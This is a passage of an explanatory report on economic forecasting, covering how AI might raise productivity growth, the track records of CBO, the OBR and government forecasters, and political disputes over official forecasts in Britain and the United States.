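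*The Dynamics Behind Artificial Intelligence's Impact on Productivity Growth* (Sytsma, 2025) finds that extra capital per hour worked contributed about 0.3 points a year to productivity growth in the 2010s and 0.9 points since 2023. Data centres could explain the increase, but capital per hour also rises faster when growth in hours slows, so the finding does not necessarily contradict CSIS. CSIS estimates that growth in labour input slowed by about 1.3 points a year. If capital earns 40 per cent of income, that alone would add about 0.5 points, which is most of the increase. The productivity figures therefore do not yet separate the effect of an AI boom from that of slow hiring.

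### Faster signals

National figures give one observation a year, while industry and firm data give dozens or thousands. If annual productivity growth in each industry has a standard deviation of 4 percentage points, and 30 industries that use AI heavily are compared with 30 that do not, the standard error of the gap after three years is about 0.6 points, so a gap of 1.2 points would be detectable. The comparison also removes the effect of anything that affects both groups equally, such as a recession.

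CSIS tested six measures of how exposed each industry is to AI, one of them based on about two million conversations with Anthropic's Claude. None predicted which industries cut hours after 2022 or where productivity sped up. An industry's tendency to keep surplus workers did predict the cuts in hours. This is good evidence that AI did not cause the productivity pick-up of 2023 and 2024, but weak evidence about the present, because the industry productivity figures end in 2024, before companies could use today's AI agents.

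Experiments on single tasks give results within months. In one that Sytsma reviews, an AI assistant helped customer service workers resolve 14 per cent more problems an hour, and novices 34 per cent more. Forecasters can use such studies to update the inputs to the productivity formula, but not to predict how many firms will use the tools or what workers will do with the time they save. Experiments can also check workers' own estimates of their productivity. In a 2025 experiment by Joel Becker and colleagues, AI slowed experienced software developers on complex work, though the developers believed it had made them faster. AI has improved greatly since, but the gap between belief and measurement is a reason to distrust surveys and company executives' optimism as evidence of productivity.

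Usage data arrive fastest but measure only adoption. They are most useful for ruling out large effects, since AI cannot have transformed an industry that hardly uses it. CSIS also recommends spending more on official statistics and supports the AI DATA Act, a Senate bill that would expand federal data collection on AI. The cost would be small compared with forecast errors worth trillions of dollars.

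### Does the record transfer to AI?

The forecasting method is one reason to think the past record applies to AI projections. CBO adds its estimate of AI's effect to a trend based largely on past averages, and a forecaster who works this way will be slow to recognize a new trend, whatever causes it.

Forecasters also depend on the same official statistics, which may be especially slow to show the effects of a technology like AI. Suppose a company produces 100 units of output and moves 5 per cent of its staff to redesigning its work around AI. Statisticians treat most of that effort as a running cost rather than an investment, so measured output falls to 95 and productivity appears to drop by 5 per cent. Later the redesigned company produces more with the same staff, and measured growth is higher than actual growth. Brynjolfsson and colleagues call this pattern the productivity J-curve. If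 it applies to AI, the gains will appear in the official data only some time after they begin.

Electric power and computers both took decades to raise productivity. An economist quoted by Fortune (2026) in July said that technologies usually take 20 to 30 years to spread and that three to five years for AI would be "a huge change".

Computers are a closer precedent for AI than the oil shocks or the 2008 crisis, because forecasters could see them coming. The economist Robert Solow joked in 1987 that computers were visible everywhere except in the productivity statistics, yet forecasters still raised their estimates about three years late. This time, CBO and the OBR have included AI in their forecasts before its effects appear in the data. That could shorten the delay, but forecasters who are looking for a boom are also more likely to see one that is not there, as many did in the 1980s.

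Expectations may also change the course of the boom. In Edge and colleagues' model, people who recognise a permanent rise in productivity growth at once push up long-term interest rates, and investment and employment fall sharply at first. When people learn slowly, the same rise in productivity growth produces a long boom in which interest rates climb only gradually, as in the late 1990s. If investors already expect AI to raise growth, the 1990s may be a poor guide to interest rates, but so far the heavy investment of 2026 looks more like the slow-learning case.

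A second objection is that breaks are rare. CBO counts three between 1973 and 2022, which makes the chance of one in any five-year period about one in four, and the chance of an upward one about one in ten. A forecaster who always assumed the trend would continue would usually have been right. Three cases are too few for precise odds, but breaks are rare enough that the famous misses are not evidence against caution.

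The third is that AI may improve too fast for any past case to be useful. Software spreads more quickly than electric motors, and AI agents might do some of the reorganising that delayed earlier technologies. None of the nine periods behind CBO's error band contains growth as fast as some economists think possible, so the band cannot be used to estimate its probability. But if AI raised productivity growth by 5 points, the first full year of data would show it, although the forecast error would by then be about four times its usual size. The record is most relevant to gains of between about 0.5 and 1.5 points, which are large enough to change a budget but small enough to go undetected for years.

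### Which way the errors might go

The full record does not justify raising today's forecasts to make up for forecasters' underestimates of growth during the computer boom, because forecasts were too high after the slowdowns of 1974 and 2006. Five-year growth forecasts from 1979 to 2018 were too high by an average of 0.2 percentage points for CBO, 0.1 for the Blue Chip consensus and 0.5 for the administration. Only the administration's average error is large enough to count as bias under CBO's rule. Celasun and colleagues found that the IMF's growth forecasts for three to five years ahead were also too high for most countries.

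More recently, White House economists projected growth of roughly 4 per cent a year from 2025 to 2028. CRFB's *Trump CEA Projections Tracker* (2026) puts actual growth at around 2.5 per cent in the 2025 fiscal year and 2.2 per cent in 2026, but cautions that many unrelated changes can cause such a gap.

There may still be good reasons to raise CBO's estimate of AI's effect, but they have to come from evidence about AI. Doug Elmendorf, a former CBO director, would include a boost larger than 0.1 points but doubts that anybody can know the right figure, according to Columbia Gorge News. AI has become cheaper and more capable since CBO made its estimate, which supports a larger boost.

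CSIS has the opposite worry, that forecasters are already counting on too much productivity growth. It calculates that borrowing could be $2.2 trillion higher over a decade if the recent gains prove temporary. That danger is real for any forecast that extends the recent 2.4 per cent growth into the future, but CBO assumes slower growth. It expects GDP to grow by 1.8 per cent a year from 2027 and payroll employment by about 0.3 per cent, which implies growth of about 1.5 per cent in output per job. The two productivity measures differ somewhat, but the gap between the two growth rates is wide.

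### Scenarios, ranges, triggers and combined forecasts

Scenarios are most useful when they put numbers on the assumptions that matter. *How Will AI Impact the Federal Budget?* (Gaudette and Moller, 2026) summarises budget estimates that the Budget Lab at Yale derived from a survey of economists and AI specialists. In the middle case, AI reduces the deficit by 1.6 per cent of GDP by 2035. The reduction is 0.8 per cent when the researchers allow for people leaving the labour force and for some spending on displaced workers. A single productivity forecast would not have shown that difference. CBO already publishes a workbook in which users can change productivity growth, labour force growth, interest rates and inflation and see the effect on the budget, so official AI scenarios would need few new tools. However, a finance minister would also need to know how likely each scenario is to decide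 how much to set aside.

Past errors provide a simple way to attach probabilities to ranges around a forecast. Becker, Krüger and Schienle (2025), in *Simple Macroeconomic Forecast Distributions for the G7 Economies*, rank the IMF's last 11 errors for a country from smallest to largest, ignoring their signs. The 50 per cent range is the forecast plus or minus the sixth error, and the 80 per cent range is the forecast plus or minus the ninth. If the errors were 0.1, 0.2, 0.3, 0.4, 0.5, 0.7, 0.8, 1.0, 1.4, 3.0 and 8.0 points, the 80 per cent range would be the forecast plus or minus 1.4 points.

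The method was chosen using data up to 2012 and tested on 2013 to 2023, which included the pandemic. The ranges contained the actual outcome about as often as they should have. Even so, the central banks of Canada, France and Germany gave no explicit measure of uncertainty with their main forecasts.

The test covers only the current and next year, while most of AI's effect would come later. In the example, the range would also be the same whether the largest error were 3 points or 30, so it shows how often forecasts miss but not by how much. Such ranges therefore need scenarios alongside them.

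A trigger is a rule, published in advance, for when new data will change the forecast. Having one would make it harder for forecasters to explain away one surprise after another, as they did in the 1990s. For example, the rule could be to raise the productivity forecast once average growth is at least 1 percentage point above the old trend, assuming yearly variation is still 1.5 points.

| Years averaged | Chance of a false alarm when nothing has changed | Chance of catching a rise of 1.5 points | Chance of catching a rise of 0.5 points |
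|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 12% | 72% | 28% |
| 5 | 7% | 77% | 23% |
| 10 | 2% | 85% | 15% |

These chances apply to a single check, and a forecaster who checked every year would raise more false alarms. The choice of indicator matters as much as the number of years. Under a rule to act when the San Francisco Fed's probability passed 50 per cent, labour productivity would already have triggered action, but total factor productivity would not have. Requiring faster output growth as well would guard against the one-off effect that CSIS describes.

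Combining forecasts is the oldest of these remedies, and CBO cites research finding that averages often beat single forecasters. But averaging cancels errors only when forecasters make different ones. If 50 forecasters' errors have a correlation of 0.9, about the level between the IMF and the private consensus, averaging them reduces the typical error by only 5 per cent. Over five years, the Blue Chip consensus had a root mean square error of 1.0 percentage points for growth, against CBO's 1.1. Averaging more forecasters who all extend the same trend would add little. Combining different methods, such as trend forecasts, task-based estimates and comparisons with electricity and computers, would help more.

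A combined figure can also mislead if people read it as the most likely result. Suppose a forecaster gives a three in four chance to an AI effect of 0.1 points and a one in four chance to 1.3 points. The average is 0.4 points, an outcome the forecaster does not expect. The middle of the distribution, which CBO aims to publish, is 0.1. CBO's small AI effect is therefore compatible with a real chance of a large one, but legislators could see that chance only if CBO also published the probabilities.

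## How politicians respond to forecasts they dispute

An official forecast of slow growth leaves a government with less money to spend or a larger deficit to justify. British and American politicians have responded to unwelcome forecasts in several ways since 2022.

| Response | Example |
|---|---|
| Criticise the record | In 2025 the White House press secretary called CBO "terrible at forecasting" |
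| Publish a rival forecast | In 2026 the White House projected growth of 3.0 per cent a year, against CBO's 1.8 |
| Bypass the forecaster | In September 2022 the British government announced large tax cuts without an OBR forecast |
| Change the rules or the leaders | In 2025 Senate Republicans measured their tax bill against a new baseline, which made most of it look free |
| Accept the forecast and act on it | In March 2025 the British government made cuts of £14 billion to meet its fiscal target |

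### The British tax cuts of September 2022

Liz Truss became prime minister on 6 September 2022, promising to raise growth to 2.5 per cent a year by cutting taxes. The OBR sent her chancellor, Kwasi Kwarteng, a draft forecast on his first day and offered to update it for his new policies, but he did not accept. On 23 September he announced tax cuts worth about £45 billion a year by 2026-27, the largest package in half a century, on top of a costly scheme to hold down energy bills. The Treasury published the cost of each tax cut, but no forecast of total borrowing or debt.

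The pound fell to a record low of about $1.03 three days later, and the interest rate on 30-year government bonds rose more than a percentage point in less than a week. Many pension funds had borrowed to increase their exposure to these bonds. When prices fell, lenders demanded more cash, the funds sold bonds to raise it, and the sales pushed prices down further. On 28 September the Bank of England offered to buy up to £65 billion of bonds to stop the spiral. Truss dismissed Kwarteng on 14 October, his successor Jeremy Hunt cancelled most of the tax cuts three days later, and Truss resigned on 20 October.

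The missing forecast probably made the crisis worse, because investors had no independent estimate of how much the government would have to borrow. But nobody can separate its effect from that of the tax cuts, which investors might have disliked just as much with an OBR forecast. Bank of England researchers later attributed at least half of the fall in bond prices to forced selling by pension funds. Truss blames other institutions for much of the crisis and wants to abolish the OBR.

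Parliament passed the Budget Responsibility Act in 2024 to prevent a repeat. The Treasury must now ask the OBR for an assessment before it announces measures that cost at least 1 per cent of GDP (roughly £30 billion) in any year. Kwarteng's tax cuts would have been well over that threshold. If the Treasury fails to ask, the OBR must produce an assessment anyway. Temporary emergency measures are exempt, so a government could still respond quickly to a pandemic. The law does not oblige a government to change its plans after a bad assessment, and a later parliament could repeal it.

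### The productivity downgrade and the OBR's chair

The OBR reviewed its productivity assumption in the summer of 2025 and told the Treasury it would lower the figure. Ministers resented the timing. The prime minister, Keir Starmer, asked why the OBR had not done the review before the 2024 election, when the Conservatives would have had to deal with the result.

The complaint has some substance. In March 2024 Hunt cut national insurance, a payroll tax, and left himself a margin of only £8.9 billion against his main fiscal target. The OBR later estimated that its productivity downgrade could cost about £16 billion a year, so the same revision in March 2024 would probably have eliminated that margin. The OBR had good reason to lower its forecast sooner, since other forecasters had already cut their estimates. But the complaint is about the timing of the downgrade and gives no reason to think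 that the new figure was too low.

The chancellor, Rachel Reeves, was then criticised for how she had described the forecast. In early November she warned of weaker productivity and hard choices ahead. After the Budget the OBR, with her agreement, published a letter showing that its 31 October forecast had the government meeting its target by about £4 billion before any new tax rises, because higher wages and inflation had offset most of the damage from lower productivity. Opponents accused Reeves of exaggerating the problem. David Miles, a member of the OBR's committee, told MPs that a £4 billion margin was consistent with a very challenging position, according to the debate republished on the website Parallel Parliament (*OBR*, 2025). He was right that the margin was thin, although Reeves had stressed the part of the forecast that got worse.

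The OBR then damaged itself on 26 November 2025, when people could guess the web address of its forecast document and read it before Reeves had begun her Budget speech. The OBR apologised that day and investigated. A minister told MPs that the OBR's report called the breach "the worst failure in the 15-year history of the OBR" and blamed its leadership over the years (Parallel Parliament, *Office for Budget Responsibility Forecasts*, 2025). Richard Hughes, the chair, resigned on 1 December.

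Hughes left over a security failure rather than a forecast, but his departure still weakened the OBR. The two remaining members of its committee ran it until a new chair arrived. MPs on the Treasury Committee can veto the government's choice of chair, a safeguard that George Osborne added in 2010 to put the OBR's independence beyond doubt, but the veto does not prevent delays. The Treasury took more than six months to nominate Jonathan Haskel, an economist at Imperial College London, and the Treasury Committee approved him in July 2026, according to the committee's *The Office for Budget Responsibility* (2026).

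### Do unelected forecasters have too much power?

In March 2025 the OBR's forecast showed that the government would miss its target. Reeves cut £14 billion, including from disability benefits, and restored a margin of £9.9 billion. Critics quoted in The Week's *Does the OBR have too much power?* complained that she had made hasty decisions to satisfy the forecasters. That summer the government abandoned the disability benefit cuts after Labour MPs rebelled.

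The critics' best argument is that noise in the forecasts disrupts budgets. Dan Davies (2026), in *headroom on the headroom*, points out that the government bases its budget on the gap between two very large numbers five years ahead. That gap swings at every forecast, and ministers find a "war chest" or a "black hole" every six months. He argues that because day-to-day spending is hard to cut, they usually adjust investment, which suffers most from sudden changes of plan.

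The size of the swings supports him. The OBR told MPs that its forecast of borrowing before new policies changes by an average of £21 billion from one forecast to the next, as Yuan Yang, a Labour MP, said in the debate republished by Parallel Parliament. If the changes follow a bell curve centred on zero, their standard deviation is about £26 billion, which gives these chances that the next forecast will wipe out the government's margin:

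| Margin against the target | Similar to the margin in | Chance that the next forecast wipes it out |
|---|---|---|
| £10 billion | March 2025 | 35% |
| £15 billion | October 2026 | 28% |
| £22 billion | November 2025 | 20% |
| £40 billion | | 6% |

A chancellor who leaves a £10 billion margin should therefore expect to need new savings or taxes after about one forecast in three, even if nothing is wrong with the economy or the forecasters. While he was chair, Hughes likewise told MPs that a small margin left policy exposed to "very small changes" in the forecast, City AM's *OBR chair* reported.

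Critics also object to the policies the system rewards. Care England's *The UKs fiscal framework* (2025) summarises evidence that Ben Zaranko and Helen Miller of the Institute for Fiscal Studies gave to a House of Lords committee. Zaranko thought ministers favour policies whose effects the OBR can measure over smaller or more experimental reforms. Miller said officials spend too much time gaming the OBR's estimates. Helen Thomas (2026), in *The next Prime Minister can change the conversation on the fiscal rules*, argues that other countries use bodies like the OBR to inform politicians, while Britain has let the OBR rule them.

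Defenders of the OBR reply that the power belongs to the chancellor, who writes the fiscal rules and decides how much margin to leave. Successive chancellors have changed the rules, which can also be too easy to satisfy. A government can meet the target for falling debt by promising restraint in later years that never comes, as the Lords Economic Affairs Committee explains in *Fortifying the fiscal framework report published* (2026). The OBR has to base its forecast on the government's stated policy, even when it finds that policy implausible.

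The Treasury Committee sided with the OBR's defenders in September 2026. In *Don't shoot the messenger* (2026), it rejected fundamental reform and warned politicians not to blame the OBR for decisions forced on them by high debt. Its chair, Meg Hillier, said that forecasts matter so much only because chancellors leave "razor-thin margins".

Both sides are partly right. The chancellor is responsible for leaving a thin margin, but ordinary forecast errors lead to policy changes under a pass-or-fail test, no matter who wrote the rule. A larger margin and less frequent testing both help. The OBR now assesses the fiscal targets once a year instead of twice, so there are fewer occasions when a small revision forces an emergency package.

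The committee also recommended a new 10-year forecast, which would have no role in judging the fiscal rules. Douglas Elmendorf, a former CBO director, supported the idea because investments often take more than five years to pay off. The record gives reasons for caution. The IMF's forecasts do little better than a simple average three to five years ahead, and a 10-year British forecast would depend almost entirely on its productivity assumption. It would be useful for comparing policies but a weak basis for deciding how much a government can borrow.

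Michael Martins (2026), in *The Chancellor should be brave and reform the OBR*, prefers an outside review like Bernanke's at the Bank of England. He argues that the OBR underestimates how far the effects of a tax change spread as businesses move, delay investment or hire fewer people. That is a reasonable subject for a review. His complaint that the OBR's models leave out shocks such as the closure of the Strait of Hormuz is weaker, because no economic model would have predicted the war.

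### The White House against CBO

The White House's forecast of 3.0 per cent growth a year depends on productivity. The White House breaks growth down into several parts, in percentage points a year:

| Source of growth | 2007 to 2019 | Forecast to 2036 |
|---|---|---|
| Population aged 16 and over | 1.0 | 0.5 |
| Share of people in the labour force | −0.3 | −0.1 |
| Share of the labour force in work | 0.1 | 0.0 |
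| Length of the working week | −0.1 | 0.0 |
| Output per hour in nonfarm business | 1.6 | 2.9 |
| Slower productivity growth outside business | −0.4 | −0.5 |
| Total | 1.8 | 3.0 |

The parts do not add up exactly because of rounding. The White House expects the population to grow half as fast as before and productivity to grow almost twice as fast. It attributes the faster productivity growth to deregulation, the 2025 tax law and AI, but does not estimate how much each contributes. If productivity grew at its 1953–2019 average of 2.1 per cent, the same calculation would give GDP growth of about 2.2 per cent.

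Productivity growth of 2.9 per cent is possible, and the White House notes that the United States managed such a pace for 15 years after 1948. But by the White House's own figures, productivity grew by 1.6 per cent a year from 2007 to 2019 and by 1.9 per cent a year from 2019 to mid-2025. Reaching 2.9 per cent would require growth to rise by 1.0 to 1.3 percentage points, close to the OECD researchers' highest estimate for AI. Unless AI's contribution is near that estimate, the other policies would have to supply much of the increase.

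The budget looks very different under the two forecasts. After ten years, an economy growing by 3.0 per cent a year is about 12 per cent larger than one growing by 1.8 per cent. *Hubris in Scorekeeping*, an essay critical of CBO, uses CBO's workbook to calculate that an extra 0.5 points of growth a year would reduce deficits by $2 trillion over ten years. Scaling that up to the 1.2-point gap between the forecasts gives nearly $5 trillion.

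The two sides also disagreed about the 2025 tax law. CBO and the Penn Wharton Budget Model, a university forecasting group, both expected an early version of the bill to raise GDP by 0.4 per cent by the end of 2034, according to Fox Business' *White House pushes back on 'remarkably low' GDP forecasts*. The White House's economists estimated a long-run gain of 2.4 to 2.7 per cent. The most favourable independent estimate, from the Tax Foundation, was 1.2 per cent.

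Administrations of both parties have issued high forecasts. *Hubris in Scorekeeping* calculates that Barack Obama's economists in 2010 expected the economy of 2020 to be 3.7 per cent larger than CBO did, and that Joe Biden's economists in 2022 forecast growth 0.3 points a year above CBO's. The 2026 gap of 1.2 points is much wider.

According to Econbrowser's *Where Is the Administration’s Economic Forecast?*, the White House budget office kept its January growth forecast unchanged in its July 2020 midyear review. Output had already fallen at a record pace that spring, during the pandemic.

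### Attacks on CBO's neutrality

When CBO estimated in 2025 that the tax bill would add trillions of dollars to deficits, Karoline Leavitt, the White House press secretary, called it "partisan and political". She said many CBO staff had donated to Democrats and none had donated to a Republican since 2000, according to NOTUS's *Leavitt Dismisses CBO as a ‘Partisan’ Institution That Can’t Be Trusted*. On another occasion she said CBO had forecast badly under both parties.

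These charges do not fit together well. A forecaster biased towards Democrats should make errors that favour them, whereas one that is wrong whichever party is in power has an accuracy problem. Staff donations would be a reason to check the forecasts for bias, but CBO's two-year growth forecasts since 1980 have an average error close to zero. CBO's director, Phillip Swagel, served in George W. Bush's Treasury.

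Some criticism was careless. One Republican critic blamed CBO for misjudging tax cuts before the Second World War and in the 1960s, but The Dispatch points out that Congress created CBO only in 1974. Bruce Thompson, a former assistant Treasury secretary, makes a more careful case. He reports that CBO underestimated federal revenue by $331 billion, or 6 per cent, in the 2025 fiscal year, and that its revenue forecasts since 1983 have been wrong by an average of 6 per cent.

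But the 6 per cent average does not distinguish overestimates from underestimates, so it cannot show that CBO usually forecasts too little revenue. Part of the 2025 miss probably came from new tariffs, which CBO does not assume before a president imposes them. Thompson also notes that in the previous year CBO underestimated the deficit by $306 billion, which made the government's finances look better than they were.

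### What the critics get right

CBO's growth forecast after the 2017 tax law was too low. In 2018 it expected growth of 2.0 per cent a year from 2018 to 2024, but *Hubris in Scorekeeping* reports that the economy grew by 2.5 per cent a year despite the pandemic. Productivity growth was about 0.3 points higher than forecast, and growth in hours worked was about 0.2 points higher. According to CBO's workbook, differences of that size would raise revenue by about $1.1 trillion over ten years, compared with the $1.4 trillion CBO had expected the tax law to cost.

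This does not show that the tax cuts nearly paid for themselves. CBO's forecast already included some extra growth from the law. Those seven years also included very large pandemic relief spending, a surge in immigration after 2021 that raised hours worked, and high inflation that pushed up tax receipts in dollars. The White House budget of February 2018 had assumed growth of about 3 per cent a year, which was too high by about as much as CBO's forecast was too low.

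CBO also underestimated growth in 2025. In September it forecast growth of 1.4 per cent over the four quarters, while the Federal Reserve forecast 1.6 per cent and the White House 1.8 per cent, according to the American Action Forum, a conservative think tank. The economy grew by 2.0 per cent, so the White House was closest.

Republicans then overreached in February 2026, when the House Budget Committee (2026) contrasted CBO's updated figure of 1.9 per cent growth for 2025 with signs that growth would be close to 3 per cent. CBO was almost exactly right, but only because a 43-day government shutdown held back growth in the last quarter. One year's result therefore proves little about a forecaster.

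The most useful criticism is about overconfidence. *Hubris in Scorekeeping* recommends that CBO regularly show how its estimates change under different assumptions. Officials object that legislators would pick whichever number suited them, and the essay replies that legislators already do this by quoting outside groups. As a smaller step, it proposes that CBO label each part of a major estimate as low, medium or high confidence, as American intelligence agencies do. A confidence label on the AI assumption would show legislators that the 0.1-point estimate is much less certain than the number of people who will reach retirement age.

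### Changing the rules and the leaders

CBO normally measures a bill against current law, under which most of the 2017 tax cuts for individuals were due to expire at the end of 2025. Extending them would therefore cost about $3.8 trillion over ten years. Senate Republicans instead measured the bill against current policy, assuming the tax cuts would continue, so extending them appeared to cost nothing. This changed how the Senate counted the bill's cost under its own rules, but the government would still have to borrow the money.

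Presidents cannot fire CBO's director, whom congressional leaders appoint, but they have more influence over the bodies that measure the economy and audit the government. In August 2025 President Trump fired the head of the Bureau of Labor Statistics hours after a weak jobs report, alleging without evidence that she had rigged the figures. The bureau produces the unemployment and inflation figures used to check forecasts, so political control of it would make the record of how accurate forecasts have been unreliable.

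In November 2026 Trump nominated Eric Ueland, a deputy director of the White House budget office, for a 15-year term as head of the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal spending. The GAO does not forecast the economy, but it can sue the government for withholding money that Congress has approved, and it has repeatedly found that the Trump administration broke the law by doing so (Rosenberg 2026, *Trump Nominates a Loyalist to Key Watchdog Role*). Ueland denied that he would be "a plant" (Heckman and Newhouse 2026, *‘I’m not here as a plant’*).

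### Does AI justify lower interest rates?

In November 2025, shortly before Trump chose him to lead the Federal Reserve, Kevin Warsh wrote that AI would be "a significant disinflationary force". Trump had been demanding lower interest rates, and Warsh's argument was an economic case for them. If AI makes workers more productive, firms can raise pay without raising prices, and the Fed can keep interest rates lower without causing inflation.

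The argument's strength depends on the size of the AI effect. Suppose pay rises by 4 per cent a year and productivity would grow by 1.5 per cent without AI.

| AI's effect on productivity growth, points a year | Productivity growth | Growth of labour costs per unit of output |
|---|---|---|
| None | 1.5 | 2.5 |
| 0.1 (CBO) | 1.6 | 2.4 |
| 1.3 (highest OECD estimate) | 2.8 | 1.2 |

CBO estimates that AI lowers cost growth by a tenth of a percentage point, which is too little to affect interest rates. The effect is large under the highest estimate, but only if workers do not win bigger pay rises as they become more productive. Workers usually do win them over time, which would shrink the benefit.

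Spending on AI also comes before the productivity gains. Levin (2026) reports in *Warsh's AI optimism may box him in at the Fed* that makers of AI chips have bought so much memory that prices of personal computers and related equipment rose 9.7 per cent in a year. Anna Paulson of the Philadelphia Fed said AI's effect on prices was clear but its effect on productivity was still unclear. Inflation had been above the Fed's 2 per cent target for almost six years.

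Even a lasting boom might not lower interest rates. According to Rugaber, Philip Jefferson, the Fed's vice chair, argued in November 2026 that permanently faster productivity growth could raise them because firms would borrow more to invest. In a simple growth model, each extra point of productivity growth raises the neutral interest rate by about a point. If that rate is 3 per cent including inflation, and AI adds 1.3 points to productivity growth, the rate would eventually rise to about 4.3 per cent.

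The case for lower rates is therefore strongest when AI has already raised output but investment and share prices have not yet responded. In 2026, the investment came first. Alan Greenspan's position in 1996 was also easier, because inflation was low and he was arguing only against raising rates.

The Fed did not act on Warsh's theory. It raised its main rate by a quarter of a point in September 2026 and held it at 3.75 to 4 per cent in October, when Warsh said most colleagues thought the increase was starting to work. A committee votes on rates, so even a chair with a strong view about AI has to persuade colleagues who are looking at current prices. Levin worries that if AI companies run into trouble, Warsh's optimism might lead him to abandon further increases too readily.

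### Do governments forecast better than independent bodies?

American administrations have been less accurate than CBO and private forecasters on growth, but not on everything. The CBO review of 2023 compares five-year forecasts made up to 2018, in percentage points:

| Variable | Average error: administration | Average error: CBO | Average error: Blue Chip | Root mean square error: administration | Root mean square error: CBO | Root mean square error: Blue Chip |
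|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Growth | 0.5 | 0.2 | 0.1 | 1.2 | 1.1 | 1.0 |
| Unemployment | −0.3 | −0.1 | −0.2 | 1.2 | 1.1 | 1.1 |
| Consumer price inflation | 0.1 | 0.2 | 0.3 | 0.7 | 0.6 | 0.8 |
| Interest rate on 10-year government debt | 0.5 | 0.9 | 1.0 | 1.3 | 1.2 | 1.2 |

Administrations forecast too much growth and too little unemployment, both of which make a budget look better. Everyone overestimated interest rates because rates kept falling for decades, but administrations were less biased than other forecasters. A government that wants its debt to look cheap forecasts low rates, and in this period lower forecasts happened to be more accurate.

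Part of the growth error may arise because Congress often refuses to pass the policies a president's forecast assumes, but that is unlikely to explain the whole gap with CBO. An extra 0.3 points a year adds up to 1.5 per cent of GDP over five years, nearly four times what CBO expected the 2025 tax bill to add in a decade. Subtracting the usual errors from the current forecasts gives growth of 2.5 per cent for the White House and 1.6 per cent for CBO. This correction is rough, because the 0.5-point average error comes mostly from administrations whose forecasts were less ambitious.

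Other countries' governments have a similar record. In 2011, the Harvard economist Jeffrey Frankel examined official forecasts from 33 countries and found that they were too optimistic on average about growth and budget balances. Growth forecasts were too high by 0.4 percentage points one year ahead and 1.8 points three years ahead. The bias was larger during booms, which governments tended to assume would last. Part of the bias reflects the slump of 2008 and 2009, which independent forecasters also missed.

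A later study by Frankel and Jesse Schreger gives better evidence of a political motive. Euro countries promise to keep their deficits below 3 per cent of GDP. Governments over the limit forecast rapid improvements that did not happen, and this bias was smaller in countries where an independent body made the budget forecasts. Pessimistic forecasts can also suit a government, as when the British Treasury forecast a recession in 2016 while the government was campaigning to stay in the EU.

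### What independent fiscal councils achieve

Many countries now have a fiscal council, an independent public body that checks the government's budget plans. Most of these councils publish their own forecasts for comparison with the government's. According to the Treasury Committee's report, only the OBR and its Belgian and Dutch counterparts produce their government's official national forecast.

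Roel Beetsma, Xavier Debrun and colleagues found in 2019 that European countries with a fiscal council had more accurate and less optimistic budget forecasts, and kept to their fiscal rules more often. Governments that already intend to be careful may be more likely to set one up, so the councils may not explain all of the difference. The result still fits the euro area evidence, in which bias was smallest where the forecasters were independent.

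In *The OBR*, Curtice, Smith and Stone (2026) argue that fiscal councils also make borrowing cheaper because investors trust the figures more. Applying estimates from academic studies to Britain's debt, they put the saving at £37 billion to £55 billion a year. Britain's debt is about £2.9 trillion, so the saving implies interest rates 1.3 to 1.9 percentage points lower than without a council. That is at least as large as the jump in long-term rates during the crisis of September 2022, and it would have to last for years. Some benefit is plausible, but one that large is hard to believe because Britain borrowed cheaply before the OBR existed.

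Independent forecasters don't have a government's motive for optimism, but they still make the errors that all forecasters share. The OBR overestimated productivity growth for most of its first 15 years, though it had no political reason to. It also depends on the Treasury for its budget. Curtice and colleagues recommend increasing that budget and setting it separately from the Treasury's, so that a minister who dislikes a forecast would find it harder to respond by cutting the OBR's funding.
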